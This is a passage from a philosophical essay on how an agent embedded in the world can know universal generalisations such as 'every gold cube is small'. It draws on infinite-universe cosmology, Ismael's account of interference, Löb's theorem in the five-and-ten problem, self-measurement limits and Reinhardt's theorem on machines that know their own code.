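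This gives an agent evidence about places she has not seen, because wherever gold comes from similar collisions and mixes with similar gas, it should be similarly spread out. It is much better evidence than a thousand small cubes from local jewellers. But it covers only what usually happens when no one intervenes. *Laws, Scientific* observes that there would have been a huge gold cube if Bill Gates had wanted to build one. Gates would need far more gold than people have ever mined, but a civilisation that could take planets apart would have enough, and no law prevents it from wanting to build a cube.

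### If the universe is infinite

George Ellis and Geoffrey Brundrit argued in "Life in the Infinite Universe" (1979) that in an infinite universe that is much the same everywhere on large scales, life should occur infinitely many times, including duplicates of the living things on Earth. Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin gave a more general argument in "Many Worlds in One" (2001). Some theories of cosmic inflation, a burst of very rapid early expansion, predict infinitely many regions the size of our observable universe. Garriga and Vilenkin argue that quantum theory allows only finitely many distinguishable histories for a region of that size. If the regions are suitably varied, every history with a positive probability should occur in infinitely many of them, including some histories with a mile-wide gold cube.

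For gold, the argument works even if the number of histories is infinite. Suppose that each region has the same tiny probability ε of containing a huge gold cube, independently of the others. The probability that none of N regions contains one is then (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 10⁻³⁰ and there are 10³² regions, we should expect about a hundred to contain a huge cube, and the probability that none does is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If there are infinitely many regions, that probability is zero, however small ε is.

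Infinity alone would not guarantee a huge gold cube. The sequence 010101… is infinite but never contains two 0s in a row, and an infinite universe could likewise endlessly repeat a region that has no such cube. The regions therefore have to vary and be independent, or close to it. The probability of a huge cube must also not shrink too fast from one region to the next. If it were 1/4 in the first region, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, there would be a 58% chance of no huge cube anywhere.

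We do not know whether the universe is infinite. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat on large scales, which fits an infinite universe. They also fit a closed universe much larger than the part we can observe, or a flat, finite one in which a traveller who went far enough would return to where she started. All these possibilities could look the same from inside our horizon.

The argument matters even if an agent is unsure that the universe is infinite. If q is her credence that the universe is infinite and varied in the required way, her credence that every gold cube is small can be at most 1 − q. Examining more nearby cubes will not help much, because she would expect those cubes to be small even if a few huge ones were scattered across an infinite universe. On Goodman and Salow's account, with the threshold at 0.99, she cannot know the generalisation if q remains above 0.01.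 She could still know that there is no huge gold cube in the solar system, or perhaps in our galaxy.

Even the claim about uranium is less secure in such a universe. The fundamental laws permit almost any process to run in reverse, so the debris of an exploding uranium sphere could, with exactly the right motions, fly together and form a sphere for an instant. *Laws, Scientific* makes a similar point about perfume, which normally spreads through a room only because its molecules rarely start out with the exact motions that would keep them in the bottle. If every arrangement with a positive probability occurs somewhere, so does a mile-wide uranium sphere that exists for a moment before it explodes. Nuclear physics rules out only uranium spheres that last, or that form in any ordinary way.

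The argument from an infinite universe does not help someone who defends premise (5), that evidence from the surveyed part does not bear sufficiently on the rest, because it relies on observations made inside the horizon to infer that the same physics and a rough uniformity hold far beyond it. An agent who finds the argument convincing does not know that every gold cube is less than a mile wide, but only because what she has learned about her own region gives her reason to think that a gold cube at least a mile wide exists somewhere else.

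## Generalisations that cover the agent itself

The obstacles described so far arise because an embedded agent sees too little of the world. But the agent's beliefs and actions are also events in that world, and some generalisations cover them.

### Ignorance, disturbance and interference

Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, distinguishes three ways of failing to find out a fact. One is ignorance, where the fact does not depend on anyone's attempt to discover it, but the inquirer is badly placed, perhaps because a wall blocks her view. Another is disturbance, where there was a fact to discover, but the inquirer's method changes it. For example, opening a fridge to see whether the light is on turns the light on, and connecting a gauge to a bicycle tyre lets out some of the air.

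In cases of interference, the fact depends on how the agent represents it. Ismael imagines a computer built to answer any question of physical fact. Someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the right answer was "yes", and if it displays "yes", the right answer was "no", so it will be wrong however much data it has. The question still has a true answer, because it is about which word will appear on a screen. A second computer could give that answer, as long as the first did not react to it, and the first could report the word correctly a minute later.

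Ismael points out that declaring that this question has no answer would not contain the problem. If a camera in the room records the screen and a visitor tells her friends what she read there, we would have to say the same about questions concerning the recording and the conversation.

Interference can also make a representation true. If someone asks the computer whether its next answer will be "yes", its answer will be true whether it displays "yes" or "no". Similarly, when an influential analyst predicts that a share price will rise, the prediction can push the price up.

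Interference does not require ignorance. Two chess players both see the whole board, but Black tries to predict White's next move and has to choose her own. Conversely, the philosopher Huw Price imagines angels who observe the world without affecting it. They might be ignorant of much, but their beliefs would never interfere with anything.

### Zhu's objection

Ismael uses interference to explain why the future seems open. Someone deciding what to do can overturn any prediction of her action that she hears, so Ismael thinks the agent cannot treat the action as a fact already there to be known. Zhu, a commentator on Ismael's article, objects that Ismael moves from unstable representations to unstable facts without justification. In a passage that Ismael quotes, he asks why he cannot hold contrary views at different times about the same fixed piece of reality.

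Ismael replies by comparing two people who keep changing their minds. A detective first suspects a burglar, then the victim's husband, then the butler. A patient wavers between a lifetime of medicine and a risky operation that might cure him. The detective's changes of mind make no difference to who committed the crime, but the patient's help determine whether he will have the operation. Ismael denies that she inferred a fact about the world from a fact about representations. In her view, the two cannot be separated when the fact in question is a representation or depends on one.

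Zhu also worries that Ismael's account would make the past unstable, since traces of an event can disappear and new ones can turn up. Ismael answers that she counts as a record any present trace that some physically possible process could read, even if no one has the tools to do so. She argues that, given the highly ordered state of the early universe, such records make past events probabilistically independent of what anyone does now. The detective can therefore treat his question as having a settled answer, even if he never finds it.

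The two philosophers may disagree less than they seem to. For Ismael, a fact is stable or unstable only relative to a particular act of representing it at a given time. She remarks that her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and she insists that her view does not threaten realism. Zhu can therefore still believe that "the patient will have the operation" is already true, if the patient does later have it. But he cannot treat the patient's question as one to answer by collecting evidence, as the detective's is. An unrestricted generalisation covers the future, so it may cover events that depend on what the agent decides after considering the generalisation.

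### A machine's answers and a person's gold

Take the generalisation that every answer a certain machine ever displays is true. If the machine has to answer every question, anyone can refute this by asking it whether its next answer will be "no". It can avoid this only by staying silent.

Now suppose that someone asks the machine about the generalisation itself, and that all its other answers, past and future, are true. If it displays "yes", the answer is true if and only if it is true, and nothing else settles whether it is. If it displays "no", the answer is true only if it is false, which is a version of the liar paradox. Checking all its other answers would not resolve this difficulty for the machine. But if nobody ever asks the machine about its own truthfulness, an engineer with a complete log can check its answers after it has been scrapped and find that they were all true.

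A generalisation can also be true because an agent has proved it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Before choosing, it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

The program might find a proof of this statement: it gets five dollars if it takes the five, and nothing if it takes the ten. It would then take the five. The first half of the statement would be true, and so would the second half, because logicians count this kind of conditional as true when its "if" clause is false. So one can prove that the statement is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement itself is provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the five.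 "Whenever this program takes the ten, it gets nothing" is then true only because the program never takes the ten. Like the people in Ramsey's example who never eat strawberries, the program never finds out what it would get by taking the ten.

Thinking about whether every gold cube is small normally has no effect on any gold. That could change if somebody could build a mile-wide cube. If a civilisation that could take planets apart announced that nobody would ever build one, and a rich eccentric then built one out of spite, the announcement would have caused its own counterexample.

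Being part of the world can also help an agent know a generalisation. Someone who could build a huge gold cube can settle whether she will build one by deciding not to. Ismael argues that this decision makes other evidence about what she will decide irrelevant. The agent still needs to know that she will keep to her decision, and Ismael notes that people decide to give up gambling and then go on gambling. The agent also needs evidence about gold cubes that other people or natural processes might produce.

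What matters is whether an agent's believing, denying or considering a generalisation could produce or prevent a counterexample. A generalisation can be about the agent without meeting this condition. For example, "Every answer this machine displays is in green letters" covers all the machine's answers, but none of them can falsify it if the screen only shows green. Nobody can interfere with "No uranium sphere is a mile wide", because the laws of nature would defeat any attempt to build one. We cannot interfere with the gold-cube generalisation because we have far too little gold, though our descendants might be able to.

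An agent has less influence over things that are farther away, though it usually knows less about them too. Ismael says that nothing she does will stop the next eclipse or affect whether a panda in the mountains of China has a male or a female cub. If the expansion of the universe continues to accelerate, no signal leaving Earth today will ever reach the most distant galaxies, so nobody here can build or prevent a gold cube there.

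This is why Ismael does not object when cosmologists describe the universe as if from outside. She says interference makes no difference to the large-scale structure of the universe, or to almost anything else cosmologists care about. It would make a difference to an attempt to state every fact, because the statement would have to cover the agent's own act of making it. Armstrong's most inclusive totality fact would also have to cover that act, whereas the totality of gold cubes includes no acts or beliefs.

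### What an observer can record about a system that contains it

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. This limit does not depend on awkward questions, and it holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system evolves deterministically.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) summarises the reason. An observer has to record its findings in its own state, so it cannot tell apart two states of the whole system that leave it in the same state. At least one such pair always exists. In classical physics, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways of varying) than the whole system. The theorem assumes that the rest of the system can differ while the observer stays the same.

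An observer can still know a generalisation about the system. Suppose that a small universe contains zero, one or two huge gold cubes, and that a detector inside it can register only "none" or "some". Even when it works perfectly, the detector cannot distinguish one huge cube from two, but it can distinguish either from none, which is enough to establish that every gold cube is small.

Breuer's limit depends on the observer being part of the system it observes. Such an observer always has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. An outside observer might also have too few states to record everything, but a large enough one could have a separate state for each state of the system.

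Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion with an argument closer to Ismael's computer example. He calls a property classical if a test for it has a predetermined result, and assumes that an observer who can test for such a property can also test for its opposite by swapping the roles of "yes" and "no". From this he argues that every observer has some classical properties that it cannot observe perfectly. One example is being about to register "no". To test itself for this property, an observer would have to register "yes" exactly when it was about to register "no", whereas a second observer could test for it without this problem.

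Being a physical object can also limit what an observer learns about other things. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) models observers and the objects they study as systems of classical particles that obey deterministic laws. An observer learns about an object through an interaction that correlates the observer's record with the object. In one example, the record shows a particle's position before the interaction and its momentum afterwards. Gonda and colleagues find that an observer can learn at most half of the object's variables if the record consists of the observer's complete state but the observer has only partial information about the initial state of the system it measures with. If measurements must also give the same result when repeated, a limit remains even for observers with full access to their own state.

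These limits come from the laws of interaction and the information available initially. They do not require the observer to be part of what it is studying, so they would also apply to an outsider subject to the same laws. They seem to allow knowledge about gold cubes, because a cube's width depends on its atoms' positions, not their momentum. The model also assumes that the observer already knows how the measuring interaction works, so it does not explain how an embedded agent could acquire that general knowledge.

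### Machines that know their own code

The universal generalisation "Everything I know is true" sounds trivial because nobody can know something false. It is less trivial for a machine that knows exactly those statements that a certain program prints, because the generalisation implies that everything the program prints is true.

The logician William Reinhardt proved that an idealised machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) sets out the assumptions of the proof. The machine knows the standard axioms of arithmetic and everything that follows logically from what it knows. All its knowledge is true, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. The machine knows its own code if it knows which program prints everything it knows.

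In a simplified version of the argument, the machine knows both that whatever it knows is true and that program p prints exactly what it knows. It can then infer that everything p prints is true. Let S be the statement "p never prints S", which can be expressed in arithmetic using a technique of Kurt Gödel's. The machine reasons that if p printed S, then S would be true, so p would not print it. Therefore p never prints S, which is S itself, so the machine now knows S. Since p prints everything the machine knows, p prints S, which makes S false. The machine would then know something false, which is impossible.

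A machine can have either kind of self-knowledge without the other. Alexander constructs a truthful machine that knows its own code exactly but does not know that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson had already shown that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. If p is the program that prints what one of these machines knows, that machine cannot know that everything p prints is true. This holds even if the machine does not recognise p as its own program, because the argument about S requires only the generalisation about p.

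A different machine can know this generalisation. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, defines one machine as "totally endorsing" another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. He proves that, among machines with a rudimentary knowledge of ordinal numbers, there is no infinite sequence in which each totally endorses the next. Two of these machines therefore cannot totally endorse each other, because alternating between them would produce such a sequence.

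These results concern machines that know about themselves, wherever the machines are. A machine outside our universe could know the code and truthfulness of one inside it, but would face the same restriction on what it can know about itself. The theorems do not apply directly to human beings, who do not know every logical consequence of what they know. The theorems also do not restrict what the ideal machines can know about gold cubes.

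### Knowing whether one knows everything

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. His model begins with a set Ω of possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it is raining, and KE is the set of states in which the agent knows that event E has occurred. Rathke makes two assumptions:

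- Truth: KE ⊆ E. The agent knows E only in states where E has occurred.
- Monotonicity: if E ⊆ F, then KE ⊆ KF. If E guarantees F, the agent knows F whenever she knows E.

Ω is itself an event, a trivial one that occurs in every state. KΩ is the set of states in which the agent knows this trivial event, and ¬KΩ is the set of states in which she does not. Rathke proves that she can never know ¬KΩ:

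K¬KΩ = ∅.

By Truth, any state in which the agent knew ¬KΩ would be in ¬KΩ. By Monotonicity, it would also be in KΩ, because ¬KΩ is a subset of Ω. No state can be in both, so the agent cannot know ¬KΩ in any state.

The theorem shows only that an agent cannot know that she knows nothing. By monotonicity, an agent who does not know Ω does not know any event, so ¬KΩ means that she knows nothing. Rathke interprets ¬KΩ as the agent's lack of knowledge of something, and concludes that she cannot know whether she knows everything, but the theorem does not support this conclusion.

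A coin toss provides a counterexample to the broader conclusion. Suppose that Ω contains two states, heads and tails, and that the agent has not seen the coin. In both states she knows Ω but knows neither heads nor tails, which satisfies Truth and Monotonicity. Since she does not know everything in either state, the proposition that she does not know everything is Ω, which she knows. If she could see the coin, she would know everything in this model and would know that she did.

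Rathke's model does not place the agent inside the world, so the theorem also holds for an outside observer. In any case, an agent can know that every gold cube is small without knowing whether she knows everything else.

### Agents smaller than their world

Emmy lives inside her world and cannot store a detailed model of it, so the true world is not among her hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that many theoretical guarantees about learning then fail. A compact generalisation such as "Every gold cube is small" avoids the storage problem because it leaves nearly everything about the world undescribed. Emmy can give it a probability directly, as with the mixed prior, but she lacks a complete model from which to derive that probability along with those of related claims, such as how often neutron stars collide or how gold spreads through a galaxy. Demski and Garrabrant list relating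 models of one world at different levels of description as an unsolved problem.

Other researchers have studied ideal agents without Emmy's limits on storage. The best-known example is Hutter's AIXI, which uses a Solomonoff prior and treats itself as separate from its environment. Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports both positive and negative results from his work with Hutter on whether AIXI can function as an embedded agent. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, instead give their agents hypotheses about whole universes that contain the agents themselves. Such an agent starts with a prior that favours simple universes, and predicts its own actions as well as its perceptions. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge on the correct probabilities.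 To ensure that this condition holds even when agents reason about one another, Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

An ideal agent can include itself among the things it predicts and still learn. But this learning is guaranteed only for what the agent will perceive and do, so its credence about gold cubes it will never observe would still depend partly on its prior.
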